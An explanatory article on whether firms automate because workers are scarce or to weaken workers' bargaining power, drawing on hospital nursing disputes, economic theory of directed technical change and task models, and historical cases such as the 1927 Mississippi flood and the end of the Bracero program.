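# Do firms automate to fill labor shortages or to shift bargaining power?

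## What is the difference between automating for lack of workers and automating to weaken them?

Automation means having machines or software do tasks that workers did before. Firms automate for many reasons, including better quality, cheap capital and pressure from competitors, but public debate tends to focus on two. Employers often say they install machines because they cannot find enough workers. Unions and other critics answer that employers could find workers if they paid and treated them better, and that employers use the machines to weaken the workers they already have. If the employers are right, machines do work that would otherwise go undone and few workers are worse off, but if the critics are right, automation moves income from workers to owners, sometimes without making the economy more productive.

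In September 2025, Henry Ford Health, a Michigan hospital group, announced an expansion of virtual nursing, in which nurses working remotely attend to patients through a screen in the room. Its announcement, *New virtual nurses provide extra layer of support for patients* (2025), cited a "longstanding nationwide nursing shortage" and a forecast that Michigan's deficit of registered nurses would reach 19% by 2037. The virtual nurses are people, so the scheme is only partly automation, but the group also planned to add software that detects fall risks and recognizes keywords, according to *The next phase in virtual nursing* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2025).

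National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, had already answered such claims from the hospital industry in general. In a 2025 memo to reporters, *NO nurse shortage*, it argued that executives talk of a shortage to justify AI and other changes that reduce the care patients get from registered nurses. The union sees "only a shortage of nurses willing to care for patients" under the conditions that hospitals set.

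### Shortage, scarcity and turnover

Economists would accept much of that last sentence but still use the word "shortage", which the union rejects. A labor shortage exists when employers want more workers at the going wage than are willing to work for it. In *When Is High Turnover Cheaper?*, a study of American trucking, Burks, Kildegaard and colleagues (2023) explain that a shortage begins when demand for the service rises and employers want to hire more people at the old wage, but no more people are willing to work for it. The shortage ends when employers raise pay, which attracts workers and reduces the number employers want, or when demand falls back. It can last if a law holds wages down, or if training takes years, as it does for nurses.

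Working conditions count here as part of the offer, so a shortage of nurses at the pay and conditions on offer is a shortage in the economist's sense. The disagreement is over whether hospitals could end it by improving the offer. National Nurses United's updated fact sheet, *There is No Nurse Shortage* (2026), reports that 4.91 million people held active registered nurse licenses in May 2025 while 3.76 million worked as registered nurses, a difference of 1.15 million. That difference overstates the reserve of available nurses because it includes retired people who keep a license, and nurse practitioners, whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts as a separate occupation. The union also cites better evidence, a survey of more than 4,000 former hospital nurses in which 65% said adequate staffing would make them likelier to return, more than named anything else. The 19% forecast does not show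 that higher pay would fail to close the projected gap between supply and demand, an objection Burks and colleagues make to similar forecasts in trucking.

Labor scarcity is a different condition. Labor is scarce when there are few workers relative to the demand for them, so that the market wage is high. No vacancy need stay unfilled. An employer who raises pay until every post is full has ended its shortage, and labor is still expensive. Burks and colleagues add that no clear line divides a shortage from a merely tight market, and that outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, such as pay that rises faster than in other jobs calling for similar skill. (On that sign they doubt the driver shortage that American trucking firms have reported for nearly forty years.)

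Turnover is also easy to confuse with shortage. The turnover rate is the number of workers who leave in a year as a percentage of the number employed, and a higher rate doesn't always mean more vacancies. In a 2015 survey that National Nurses United cites in support of California's staffing law, California hospitals had a median turnover rate of 3.2%, against 8.7% in New York. The union says that California also did better on vacancies, but its figures put the vacancy rate at 6.9% in California and 5.9% in New York. New York hospitals lost nurses faster but had a smaller share of posts empty, presumably because they also replaced nurses faster.

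### Rents and bargaining power

An outside option is what a worker or a firm gets if they do not reach an agreement with each other. A worker's outside option is usually the next-best job, while a firm's may be another worker, a supplier abroad or a machine.

Some workers earn more than their outside option. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2024) calls the excess a worker rent. Rents can come from union bargaining, licensing rules, custom, or employers who pay above the market so that staff will value the job and work hard. They don't include extra pay for dangerous or unpleasant work, which compensates workers for the conditions, or high pay for a specialist skill that other employers would also pay for. An employer who pays large rents should have more applicants than places.

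Bargaining power is the ability of workers or the employer to win a larger share of what they produce together. Suppose an hour of work adds $30 to a firm's revenue after other costs, and the worker's next-best job pays $20. The worker and the firm then have $10 to divide. Workers with little bargaining power might get $21 an hour, while those with a strong union might get $26.

### One machine, two cases

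Suppose a machine can do the same hour's work for $24. In case A, labor is scarce and every employer in the area has to pay $26 an hour. In case B, a union has won $26 at this firm, but the workers' next-best job pays $20. Assume that workers who lose their jobs move straight to their next-best one, where their pay equals the value they add to output.

| Per hour of work | Case A: scarce labor | Case B: union wage |
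|---|---|---|
| Wage at the firm | $26 | $26 |
| Next-best job | $26 | $20 |
| Cost of the machine | $24 | $24 |
| Firm's saving from automating | $2 | $2 |
| Worker's loss | $0 | $6 |
| Net result for society | $2 gain | $4 loss |

In both cases the firm saves $2 by automating. In case A the machine uses $24 of resources and frees a worker who produces $26 elsewhere, so society also gains $2. In case B the machine uses the same $24 of resources but frees a worker who produces only $20 elsewhere. The worker's $6 loss is an example of rent dissipation, the loss of worker rents when automation removes the jobs that paid them. The firm gains $2 of the $6, and society loses the other $4 because the machine costs that much more than the worker produces elsewhere. In general, according to Acemoglu and Restrepo, automation is wasteful when the machine costs less than the wage but more than the worker's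 output in the next-best job.

A machine can raise total output even when it replaces workers who earn rents. If the machine in case B cost $18, the firm would save $8 and the worker would still lose $6, so society would gain $2. The worker would have the same grievance even though total output rose.

In case B, any wage between $20 and $24 would leave both the firm and the workers better off than the machine does, so the union may sometimes settle for $23. The firm then buys no machine, and $3 an hour passes from workers to the firm. Acemoglu and Restrepo's result holds only if wages do not fully adjust, perhaps because a national contract or a licensing rule fixes them. They say the result fails where workers and firms bargain over pay and employment together and reach an efficient deal.

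An employer has monopsony power when it can pay workers less than they add to output because they cannot easily leave. In that case, the employer's complaint and the critics' complaint can both be true. Take an employer with ten workers at $20 an hour who can attract an eleventh only by offering $20.50, and who must then pay everyone the same. The eleventh worker costs $20.50 plus ten raises of 50 cents, or $25.50 an hour in all. A machine that does the job for $24 an hour is cheaper, although a person was willing to do it for $20.50. The employer is right that it cannot find another worker at $20, and a critic is right that a modest raise would fill the post. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that monopsony pushes firms toward too much automation in much the same way as rents do, although here the workers are underpaid.

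Hospital nursing may be closer to this situation than to case B. In a study of 132 Pennsylvania hospitals cited by National Nurses United, 27.4% of nurses after the pandemic intended to leave their employer within a year, which suggests they were not earning large rents. The union also says many hospitals bind newly licensed nurses with training debts, which would make leaving costly.

### Intent and effect

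In both cases the manager compares $26 with $24 and buys the machine. An observer who knows only that the firm automated and saved money cannot tell which case it was in. The manager may not know either, since the firm's accounts do not record what its workers could earn elsewhere.

Managers' intent in automating is distinct from its effect on bargaining power, and intent is often mixed. Henry Ford Health's chief nursing officer, Eric Wallis, expected to recoup the cost of virtual nursing equipment through patient safety, nurse retention and labor savings, Becker's Hospital Review reported. Retention fits the shortage explanation, labor savings fit both explanations, and safety fits neither. Hwang (2024) is more certain about motives, writing in the union magazine article *Risky Business* that hospitals' real goal is "to increase profits by cutting nursing staff" and to deskill those who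 remain. But firms short of workers also automate to raise profits, so proving a profit motive would not show which explanation is correct.

Automation can affect workers' bargaining power even when managers don't intend it and dismiss no one. At Keck Medicine, a hospital system in Los Angeles, managers brought in software called Clairvia that rates how much nursing each patient needs, which helps determine how many nurses work a shift. Hwang reports that the nurses demanded to bargain and prepared a picket, and management then put in writing that only a registered nurse could make the final decision. Even so, one nurse there said the hospital had since gradually cut backup nurses' hours because the system showed too little demand for them. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a critical study for the AI Now Institute, make such effects on power their main concern. They dispute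 that there is a nurse shortage, and argue that people should judge hospital AI by where it concentrates power as well as by whether it works.

### Observations that could tell the accounts apart

Since the purchase itself is uninformative, researchers have to look at what surrounds it. Five observations help, and each can mislead when taken alone.

1. Does the wage exceed the next-best job? This separates case A from case B directly. Nobody can observe a worker's next-best job, so Acemoglu and Restrepo use stand-ins: pay gaps between industries and occupations for similar workers, the pay cut people take after losing a job, and quit rates, since workers seldom leave a job that pays rents. The difficulty lies in making sure that a pay gap does not reflect skill or bad conditions.

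2. Do machines replace leavers or dismissed workers? In July 2026 Montefiore Medical Center in New York laid off 12 nurses who had documented for insurers that patients' care was necessary. Their union says that AI software replaced them, and the hospital calls the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading", according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). An employer who dismisses people from a post had workers willing to do it at the going wage, so a shortage in that post cannot be the reason. Scarcity still could be, because a firm in case A also lets its $26 workers go. Nor does the absence of layoffs clear an employer, who can shrink a well-paid workforce by leaving posts empty as people retire.

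3. What happens to the pay of those who stay? If machines only fill gaps, the remaining workers should keep their pay, and may gain if the equipment makes them more productive. A fall toward what similar workers earn at other firms suggests that they have lost a rent. If pay falls at all those firms together, the likelier cause is that automation has reduced the demand for that kind of labor and made it less scarce.

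4. Does adoption follow strikes or falls in labor supply? A firm that automates after young workers move away, or after a cohort retires, is behaving as the shortage account says. Adoption soon after a strike points toward bargaining. The Montefiore layoffs came in the same year as a 41-day strike that won the city's nurses contract safeguards on AI, and one of the dismissed nurses said that workflows had already changed when they returned to work. That sequence is suggestive, but a hospital may plan software long before a strike, and one case cannot show what it would have done without one.

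5. Does pay fall where no machine arrives? A machine that nobody installs saves no labor, so on the shortage account it should leave pay alone. On the bargaining account the option to buy it is enough, as with the union that settles for $23. Hippocratic AI, a company that sells AI assistants to hospitals, initially promoted a rate of $9 an hour, according to Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*. An employer can quote such a price in pay talks without buying anything, although it will carry weight only if the assistant could really do the job. Researchers also have to rule out a simpler cause, which is that workers displaced at automated firms compete for jobs at the others and pull pay down there.

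Plans to automate can change bargaining before the machines arrive. Hyundai Motor plans to use humanoid robots at a plant in Georgia from 2028 and to extend them to other factories later. In June 2026 more than 86% of its roughly 40,000 union members voted for a strike, as Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, and their demands included guaranteed employment. A union that uses its leverage to win job guarantees has less left to win higher wages. Yet the union also asked for a bonus worth 30% of the previous year's net profit, so the prospect of robots had not deterred it from making large pay demands.

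## When does theory say that scarce labor leads to automation?

Employers who say they automate because they lack workers are drawing on an old idea in economics. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), John Hicks wrote that a change in the relative prices of labor, capital and other factors of production is "itself a spur to invention", particularly to inventions that economize on whichever factor has become more expensive. Hicks called these inventions "induced" and the rest "autonomous". A review in The Spectator (1933) noted that this response is delayed in Hicks's account, because machinery lasts for years and employers who face high wages switch to labor-saving equipment only as their old equipment wears out.

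In a 1962 book, the economic historian H. J. Habakkuk applied the idea to whole countries, arguing that American manufacturers mechanized faster than British ones in the nineteenth century because American labor was scarce and expensive. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu collects similar arguments in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010). Robert Allen holds that the spinning jenny and the water frame spread rapidly in Britain because high wages made them more profitable there than in France and India. Mark Elvin suggests that Chinese producers abandoned an advanced hemp-spinning wheel, which they had used in the fourteenth century, because labor was cheap. These places differed in many ways besides wages, so the comparisons make the idea plausible but don't establish it.

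W. E. G. Salter raised a more basic objection in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960). He argued that expensive labor gives employers a reason to look for savings of any kind, not labor-saving inventions in particular. Employers want to reduce total costs, and a dollar saved on fuel or equipment is worth as much as a dollar saved on wages.

Part of the answer is that a firm can save more on a factor that makes up more of its costs. Suppose a firm spends $60 on labor and $40 on equipment. An invention that cuts labor needs by 10% saves $6, and one that cuts equipment needs by 10% saves $4. If wages rise by a quarter and the firm keeps all its staff, the wage bill becomes $75 and the labor-saving invention saves $7.50. But if the firm manages with a fifth fewer people, the wage bill returns to $60 and the invention again saves $6. So higher wages strengthen the incentive to save labor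 only when firms find it hard to manage with less of it.

Economists measure that difficulty with the elasticity of substitution, another concept from Hicks's book. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two factors they use when their relative price changes by 1%. At an elasticity of one, as in the example, the change in quantity cancels the change in price, so each factor's share of costs stays the same. Below one, the factor that becomes more expensive makes up a larger share of costs.

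### Inventing for scarce workers or for plentiful ones

Directed technical change is the theory that the prices and quantities of labor and capital influence which technologies people invent and adopt. In *Directed Technical Change* (2001 working paper, published in a journal in 2002), Acemoglu identified a price effect, which encourages inventions for the scarce factor, and a market-size effect, which encourages inventions for the abundant one.

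Acemoglu (2024), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, a set of lecture slides, works through a version with skilled and unskilled workers. Each group makes its own kind of good, using machines designed for that group. An inventor patents a machine and sells it to every firm that employs those workers. Firms buy more of the machine when the good sells for a higher price, because each unit of output then brings in more. They also buy more when there are more workers to use it. Dividing the profit on a machine for skilled workers by the profit on one for unskilled workers gives

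R = p^(1/β) × q

where R is the relative profit, p is the price of the goods that skilled workers make relative to the price of the others, q is the number of skilled workers per unskilled worker, and β is the workers' share of revenue in producing each good. The term p^(1/β) is the price effect and q is the market-size effect.

The two effects work against each other, because when skilled workers become scarce (q falls), their goods become scarce too and p rises. Working out how far p rises gives

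R = c × n^(−1/σ) × q^((σ−1)/σ)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two groups, n is the number of machine types that already exist for skilled workers relative to the number for unskilled ones, and c is a constant. Suppose the number of skilled workers halves while n stays the same:

| Multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price effect | 4 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Market-size effect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
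| Relative profit | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |

When the groups are hard to substitute (σ = 0.5), the price of skilled workers' goods rises so much that inventing for skilled workers becomes twice as profitable, even though there are half as many customers. When they are easy to substitute (σ = 2), inventors turn to inventing for unskilled workers. The formula also answers Salter's objection. For a given n, relative profit rises and falls with the ratio of skilled workers' total pay to unskilled workers' total pay, so a group's share of income attracts inventors, and a high wage matters only if it raises that share.

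A machine designed for a group of workers can reduce demand for them. If σ is below one, a tool that doubles each skilled worker's output makes their goods so plentiful that the price more than halves relative to other goods, and employers need fewer skilled workers. Acemoglu's slides show that innovation shifts relative demand away from the group that has become scarcer, whatever the value of σ. When σ is low, inventors make tools that raise the scarce workers' output, and when it is high, they improve the alternatives to those workers.

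This is close to what Hicks expected, and it limits how much workers gain from being scarce. According to the slides, most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers lie between 1.4 and 2. At 1.5, halving the number of skilled workers raises their relative wage by 59% if technology stays the same, but by only 41% once inventors have responded. Above 2, their relative wage ends up lower than it started. Workers can lose part of the wage gain from scarcity this way even if no employer set out to weaken their bargaining power.

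The theory also complicates Habakkuk's story. Many nineteenth-century inventions replaced skilled artisans. Interchangeable parts, for example, displaced craftsmen first in firearms, then in clocks, sewing machines and eventually bicycles. In the slides, Acemoglu attributes this to the market-size effect, since the number of unskilled workers was growing fast, whereas Habakkuk attributed it to labor scarcity. Both can be right if craftsmen were scarce while unskilled workers were plentiful, but then an explanation based on scarcity has to specify which workers were scarce.

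### When a machine lowers the value of another worker

Theories of directed technical change explain which technologies inventors pursue, but not whether labor scarcity leads to more technology overall. It may not, because a smaller workforce has fewer people to use a new machine, and high wages leave firms with less profit to invest.

A smaller workforce can make a tool that helps workers a worse purchase and a robot that does a worker's job a better one. Suppose a workshop can buy a scheduling tool for $15 an hour that adds $2 an hour to each worker's output. The tool is worth buying with ten workers, when it adds $20 an hour, but not with six, when it adds $12. The workshop can also buy a robot that does one person's work for $24 an hour. With ten workers, the robot would act as an eleventh and add only $20 an hour, so it is not worth buying. With six, it would act as a seventh and add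 $28, so it is.

The two machines also have opposite effects on the marginal product of labor, which is what one more worker adds to output. The tool raises it by $2. The robot lowers it, because the next person hired after ten workers and a robot adds only as much as a twelfth worker would. Acemoglu's 2010 paper proves more generally that labor scarcity encourages technologies that lower the marginal product of labor, which he calls strongly labor saving, and discourages those that raise it, which he calls strongly labor complementary.

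The proof needs little more than a first-order condition. Let G(L, θ) be the value of output with L workers and technology level θ, and let C(θ) be the cost of that technology. The supplier of the technology chooses θ to make G − C as large as possible, so at the best level a little more technology adds as much to output as it costs:

∂G/∂θ = C′(θ)

Differentiating both sides with respect to L shows how the best level changes with the number of workers:

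dθ/dL = (∂²G/∂L∂θ) ÷ (C″(θ) − ∂²G/∂θ²)

The denominator is positive because each extra unit of technology costs more and adds less than the one before. The sign of the effect of L on θ therefore depends on the cross-derivative ∂²G/∂L∂θ, which measures both how much an extra worker raises the return on technology and how much better technology raises the marginal product of labor. If the cross-derivative is negative, a fall in L raises θ.

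Acemoglu illustrates the negative case with an economy in which a higher technology level, θ, shifts work from labor to capital. With capital and land fixed at one unit each, output is 3[θ + (1 − θ)L^(1/3)] and technology costs 3θ²/2. The cross-derivative of output with respect to θ and L is −L^(−2/3), and the best choice of θ is 1 − L^(1/3). When L is 1/64 (say, 1,000 workers), θ is 3/4 and the wage is 4. If L falls to 1/125 (512 workers), θ rises to 4/5 and the wage to 5. If θ had stayed at 3/4, the wage would have risen to 6.25, so automation takes away more than half of the raise that scarcity would have brought.

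Acemoglu finds that the negative case, in which better technology lowers the marginal product of labor, cannot arise in some of the most widely used growth models. In the Cobb-Douglas model, where labor and capital receive fixed shares of income, better technology always raises the marginal product of labor, so labor scarcity slows progress. A technology that multiplies what each worker can do may lower labor's marginal product, but only if capital and labor are hard to substitute. With constant returns to scale, if workers as a group earn twice what capital earns, the elasticity of substitution has to be below one third.

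Acemoglu finds that machines that take over workers' tasks tend to be labor saving, and always are in a version of the model with a third, fixed factor such as land. The claim that scarcity encourages technology is therefore stronger for automation than for technology in general. A shrinking workforce could lead a warehouse to buy robots and a design studio to put off buying better software. In Acemoglu's extension to many industries, scarcity likewise speeds up technology in some and slows it in others.

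Scarcity can lead to automation without raising total output. Acemoglu shows that if each firm in a competitive market chooses its own technology and knowledge does not spill over to other firms, the choice already makes the most of the workers available. In that case, American machines would have suited American conditions but reduced output in Britain, since otherwise British firms would already have bought them. Scarcity can cause a technological advance only if the technology has some benefit that its buyer or seller does not capture, such as knowledge that other firms can copy.

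### The decision task by task

*Automation* (Restrepo 2023), a review of the research, sets out the task model that economists now usually use to study automation. Making a product requires many tasks, and a worker or a machine can do each one. The firm automates a task if a machine costs less per unit of work than a worker does. A worker's cost per unit is the hourly wage divided by the amount of work done in an hour.

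Take a warehouse where the wage rises from $20 to $25 an hour:

| Task | Done per worker-hour | Labor cost per unit at $20 | Labor cost per unit at $25 | Machine cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving pallets | 10 | $2.00 | $2.50 | $1.50 |
| Packing boxes | 50 | $0.40 | $0.50 | $0.45 |
| Checking returns | 20 | $1.00 | $1.25 | $3.00 |

Machines move the pallets and people check the returns at either wage, so the raise changes only whether people or machines pack the boxes. A wage increase therefore leads firms to automate only tasks for which an adequate machine exists and was already nearly competitive with workers.

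Whether the firm automates depends on workers' productivity and the cost of the machine as well as the wage. If packers who earn $25 can pack 62.5 boxes an hour, a box costs 40 cents again and the firm keeps them. If the cost of machine packing falls to 38 cents, the firm automates even at the old wage of $20, with no shortage, scarcity or union involved. Restrepo's main exercise also starts from a change in technology, a new machine that can do a task only people could do before.

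The size of the saving also matters. At the $25 wage, automating packing saves 5 cents on a 50-cent box, or 10%, although it displaces every packer. Restrepo calls technologies with small savings "so-so" and notes that savings are larger when the machines are highly productive or the skills they replace are scarce.

### Two sources of the same wage

The warehouse's calculation is the same whatever the reason for the $25 wage. Young people may have moved away, a union may have won a raise, or the state may have set a minimum wage. The basic task model assumes that firms pay workers no rents, so a high wage reflects scarcity or skill. Acemoglu and Restrepo drop that assumption, but firms in their model still use the same rule to decide whether to automate.

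The equivalence is exact in Acemoglu's 2010 example. If all 1,000 workers stay but the government sets a minimum wage of 5, employers would keep about 716 of them with technology fixed at 3/4, and 512 once technology has risen to 4/5. The wage, employment and technology are then the same as in the economy that lost 488 workers, but here the 488 are still present and would work for 5 if anyone hired them. An observer would have to look for them outside the firms, among the unemployed or, in an economy with other jobs, in worse-paid work.

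Real cases can be just as hard to interpret. Acemoglu cites a reform that changed how Medicare, the American public health insurance program for older people, paid hospitals. Without a worker shortage or a strike, the reform raised labor costs at hospitals with many Medicare patients, which then appear to have adopted more technology. Similarly, Acemoglu's 2001 paper applies directed technical change to the large push for higher wages in continental Europe in the 1970s and suggests that it may have led to innovation that favored capital.

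The equivalence holds only if employers hire fewer people at higher wages even after technology has adjusted. Acemoglu constructs an economy where this fails because technology responds so strongly that more workers mean higher wages. That economy has three possible wages, 1, 2 and 3, and employment is highest at 3. A minimum wage between 2 and 3 would typically rule out the two lower outcomes and could raise employment, whereas a fall in the supply of workers tends to reduce wages. The equivalence also assumes that employers take the wage as given and then choose how many people to hire, so it may not hold when a union bargains over jobs or can claim part of the return on a machine after the firm has bought it.

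Most of these models describe scarcity, not shortage, because the wage adjusts until every post is full. An employer who cannot fill a post at the going wage compares the cost of a machine with the value of the work left undone or with the full cost of a raise, as the employer with monopsony power did when it bought a $24 machine at a $20 wage. In the basic task model, no firm paying $20 would buy that machine unless it worked faster than a person. A machine that costs more than the labor it replaces may therefore be a sign of a hiring problem, but an employer might also pay extra for better quality or to gain an advantage in the next round of pay talks.

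## Do firms automate when the supply of workers falls?

In theory, a fall in the supply of workers could either speed up or slow down automation, so the question has to be answered with evidence. Checking whether places that lose workers also install machines is not enough, because machines can drive workers away.

Between 1940 and 1970, the black population of the lower Mississippi region fell sharply, while tractors and mechanical pickers replaced mules and hand labor on cotton farms. Some historians hold that the machines pushed workers out, and others that owners mechanized because workers were leaving. Neil Fligstein, in *The Transformation of Southern Agriculture and the Migration of Blacks and Whites*, traces the change to federal subsidies in the 1930s. He argues that the payments led large owners to grow less cotton, buy tractors and displace their tenants, so mechanization came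 before the loss of workers.

To separate cause from effect, researchers look for an event that removed workers for a reason unrelated to machines. They then compare the change in machine use in places that lost many workers with the change in similar places that lost few, a method called difference-in-differences. If farm equipment grows by 50% in the first group and by 20% in the second, they attribute the 30-point gap to the event. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. The comparison cancels out anything that affects every place equally, such as a nationwide fall in the price of tractors.

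### The Mississippi flood of 1927

*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2014) uses the Mississippi flood of 1927 to study what landowners do when they lose workers. The river broke through its levees and flooded 26,000 square miles. White planters controlled many of the refugee camps, where guards made black refugees work and beat those who tried to leave. Many black families then moved away for good.

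Hornbeck and Naidu compared flooded and dry counties in the same state, using 163 cotton-growing counties followed from 1900 to 1970. Between 1920 and 1930, the black share of the population fell by 14% in a fully flooded county relative to a dry one. By 1940, the value of farm equipment was between 46% and 81% higher in flooded counties, depending on whether they adjusted for differences in geography. Flooded counties also had about four more tractors per hundred farms in 1940, though they started from a very low base.

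The flood also destroyed equipment, but the gap between flooded and dry counties does not seem to come from owners replacing old machinery with newer models. If it did, the gap should have appeared at once and closed as dry counties replaced their own equipment. Instead, there was no clear gap in 1930, and by 1970 it was wider than in 1940. Planters also replaced their drowned mules and horses, which suggests that they first rebuilt the old system. Counties near other large Southern rivers, which did not flood, showed no similar change after 1927.

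A harder objection is that the subsidies Fligstein describes may explain the gap in equipment, which opened in the same decade, the 1930s. Hornbeck and Naidu got similar results after controlling for five kinds of New Deal spending in each county, but they acknowledge that the flood may have influenced that spending, since politicians could use contacts they had made while seeking flood relief. There are also no wage figures by county, so the rise in labor costs is inferred from higher crop output per person.

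The flood is also an odd example of labor scarcity, because total population barely changed. White people moved into the flooded counties as black people left. The counties lost workers whom planters had been able to hold at low pay. In Hornbeck and Naidu's model, black workers earned less from planters than they could have earned in the North, because leaving was costly and because planters offered some protection from white violence. The flood lowered the cost of moving and destroyed trust in that protection, which improved the workers' outside option and reduced the planters' monopsony power.

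To keep their workers, planters had the Red Cross issue passes that returned refugees to their plantations. LeRoy Percy, a prominent planter, called the loss of labor the most serious problem in the flooded territory. In 1931 Mississippi's agricultural extension service presented mechanical farming as a possible solution to black migration. Land values did not jump after the flood, so landowners do not seem to have expected to gain from mechanizing. Planters put off buying machines until their power over workers weakened.

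### The immigration quotas of the 1920s

Congress limited immigration from Europe in 1921 and tightened the limits in 1924. The quotas favored northern and western Europe, so southern and eastern Europeans fell from 70% of all immigrants in the 1910s to 15% after 1924. Abramitzky, Ager and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Immigration Restrictions on Local Labor Markets*, compared areas that the quotas affected to different degrees. Immigration fell far more in an area whose immigrants in 1900 were Italian than in one with equally many Germans.

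Abramitzky and colleagues divided the country into 460 local labor markets and found that employers' responses depended on the industry:

- In urban areas, other workers replaced the missing immigrants. For each percentage point of exposure to the quotas, these areas received 1.5 fewer recent European immigrants per 100 residents and 2.6 more people of other kinds, about a quarter of them from Canada, Mexico and the Caribbean. Manufacturers' horsepower per worker did not rise.
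- In rural areas, nobody replaced them. Farmers planted more wheat, which relied more on machinery, and less hay and corn. Their spending on hired labor fell by about 3.5% for each point of exposure.
- In mining areas, nobody replaced them either, but mine owners still did much of the drilling, blasting and loading by hand, and suitable machines arrived only in the 1940s. The industry shrank, and capital per worker fell.

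Only the farmers mechanized, because factory owners could find other workers and mine owners had no adequate machine to buy. A lack of automation is therefore poor evidence that employers have enough workers, since they may, like the mine owners, have no suitable machine.

The evidence of farm mechanization is indirect. The Census of Agriculture did not count tractors until 1925, so the researchers had to rely on farmers' choice of crops. The Census did not record incomes until 1940, so they estimated the earnings of American-born workers from their occupations and other characteristics. They found no gain in the areas that lost more immigrants, although this measure would miss raises within an occupation. Average manufacturing wages did rise by about 1% for each percentage-point fall in the foreign-born share, a marginally significant result. The researchers think wages probably rose at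 first and attracted the newcomers, whose arrival then reversed the gain.

Harry Jerome, an economist who examined several hundred plants at the time, told the American Economic Association in 1927 that immigration restriction had not clearly caused any marked change in manufacturing. Jerome said mechanical improvements had begun in the boom after the First World War.

Evidence from periods when the supply of workers rose fits this pattern. Ethan Lewis found that American areas that received more low-skilled workers were slower to adopt factory automation (cited in Abramitzky and colleagues).

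### The end of the Bracero program

From 1942 to 1964, agreements between the United States and Mexico allowed Mexican laborers, known as braceros, to work on American farms for a season. At its height the program supplied almost half a million workers a year. In 1962 the government raised the wage that growers had to pay braceros, and on December 31, 1964, it ended the program, mainly to improve pay and employment for domestic farm workers.

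In 1966 the Secretary of Labor claimed that ending the bracero program had created tens of thousands of jobs for Americans. He based this on a rise in domestic farm employment in three states, without comparing them with states that had never used braceros. Clemens, Lewis and Postel made that comparison in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2018), using government records of how many braceros worked in each state.

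Clemens and colleagues ranked states by the share of Mexicans among seasonal farm workers in 1955. The share was above 20% in six states, including California and Texas. For a state where braceros made up 30% of the workforce, they calculated that losing the braceros would have raised wages by about 12% if growers had changed nothing about how they farmed. If growers had only added more equipment of the kinds they already used, wages would have risen by about 3%.

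The data are inconsistent with both figures. Farm wages moved similarly in states with many braceros and states with few, and in both groups they grew more slowly after 1964 than in states with none. Domestic employment did not rise faster in the states that had braceros either.

Growers had replaced many of the braceros with machines. Tomato harvesters had been available since the late 1950s and roughly doubled how much each worker could harvest, but few growers had bought them. In California, which relied heavily on braceros for tomatoes, adoption rose rapidly as soon as the program ended. Adoption did not change suddenly in Ohio, where the program's end did not affect tomato growers. Growers of crops with no comparable machine cut production instead. Output fell sharply and stayed low for years in five of the six such crops that Clemens and colleagues examined, while tomato and cotton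 output dipped only briefly.

Growers might also have replaced braceros with unauthorized Mexican workers, which would explain the flat wages even if growers had not mechanized. But border officials recorded that more than 99.5% of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 returned to Mexico, and border arrests did not rise much just after the program ended. Plans to mechanize could also have helped end the program, if growers who already intended to buy machines stopped defending it in Congress. But voting records show that support fell only among representatives of states that did not rely on braceros.

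The evidence on wages is stronger than the evidence on machines. Clemens and colleagues call the evidence on machines suggestive, and it consists mainly of the contrast between California and Ohio and the pattern across crops. An older estimate for a single crop does show a wage gain. *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (Working Immigrants, 2017) summarizes this estimate, in which wages for picking winter melons rose by 67%, acreage fell by 26%, and growers hired many more domestic workers. Melons had no harvesting machine, so one would expect higher pay and less planting. A wage gain for pickers of one crop need not show up in a state's average farm wage.

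### Why mechanization could keep wages flat

Employers lost a large part of their workforce but did not have to raise pay. Clemens and colleagues explain this with a model in which growers use an older method and a machine method side by side.

Suppose that picking an acre takes 100 hours by hand, or 50 hours with a machine that costs $100 an acre to rent. At a wage of $2 an hour, both methods cost $200 an acre. If the wage were higher, every grower would switch to machines, and demand for labor would fall. If it were lower, every grower would pick by hand, and demand would rise. So as long as growers use both methods, the wage stays at $2. Take 1,000 acres and a workforce that shrinks by a quarter:

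| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work available | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Acres picked by hand | 600 | 200 |
| Acres picked by machine | 400 | 800 |
| Hourly wage | $2 | $2 |

When growers lose 20,000 hours of labor, they switch 400 acres to machine picking and the wage does not change. The wage starts to rise only when fewer than 50,000 hours are available, because growers then cannot harvest every acre even with machines. Growers without a machine reach that point sooner, and the wage rises until some of them find it cheaper to leave land unplanted or grow something else.

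The example also shows that flat wages do not prove that workers are plentiful, because employers can buy machines instead of raising pay. By 1966, growers had lost a large group of workers and were buying machines to compensate, but an observer looking only at wages could have concluded that they had never lacked workers.

Scarcity did not raise domestic farm workers' pay, because a machine that was just about worth buying limited what growers would pay. Automation eliminated the entire raise that scarcity would otherwise have brought, compared with more than half of it in Acemoglu's theoretical example.

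Machinery is the more convincing explanation for the flat wages, because growers kept up production best in the crops they could mechanize. The wages alone do not prove it, since removing braceros might not have raised domestic workers' pay if the two groups did different jobs.

### From buying machines to inventing them

The tomato harvester already existed when the braceros left, so its spread shows that scarcity can lead employers to adopt a machine. San (2023), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, asked whether scarcity also leads people to invent machines, as the theory of directed technical change predicts.

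San compared 16 crops that relied on foreign seasonal workers to different degrees, from 55% of hours worked in lettuce to 2% in tobacco. San used a computer search of patent texts to match 2,563 harvesting and mowing patents from 1948 to 1985 to these crops. After 1964, each additional percentage point in the foreign share of hours was associated with 3.3% more patents a year. A crop one standard deviation above another in its reliance on foreign workers gained about 2.9 more patents a year, compared with an earlier average of about four.

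The effect peaked three or four years after the program ended and lasted at least 15 years. San reads the quick response as a sign that some inventions were nearly finished and needed only an added incentive, and the long duration as a sign that people also invented things they otherwise would not have.

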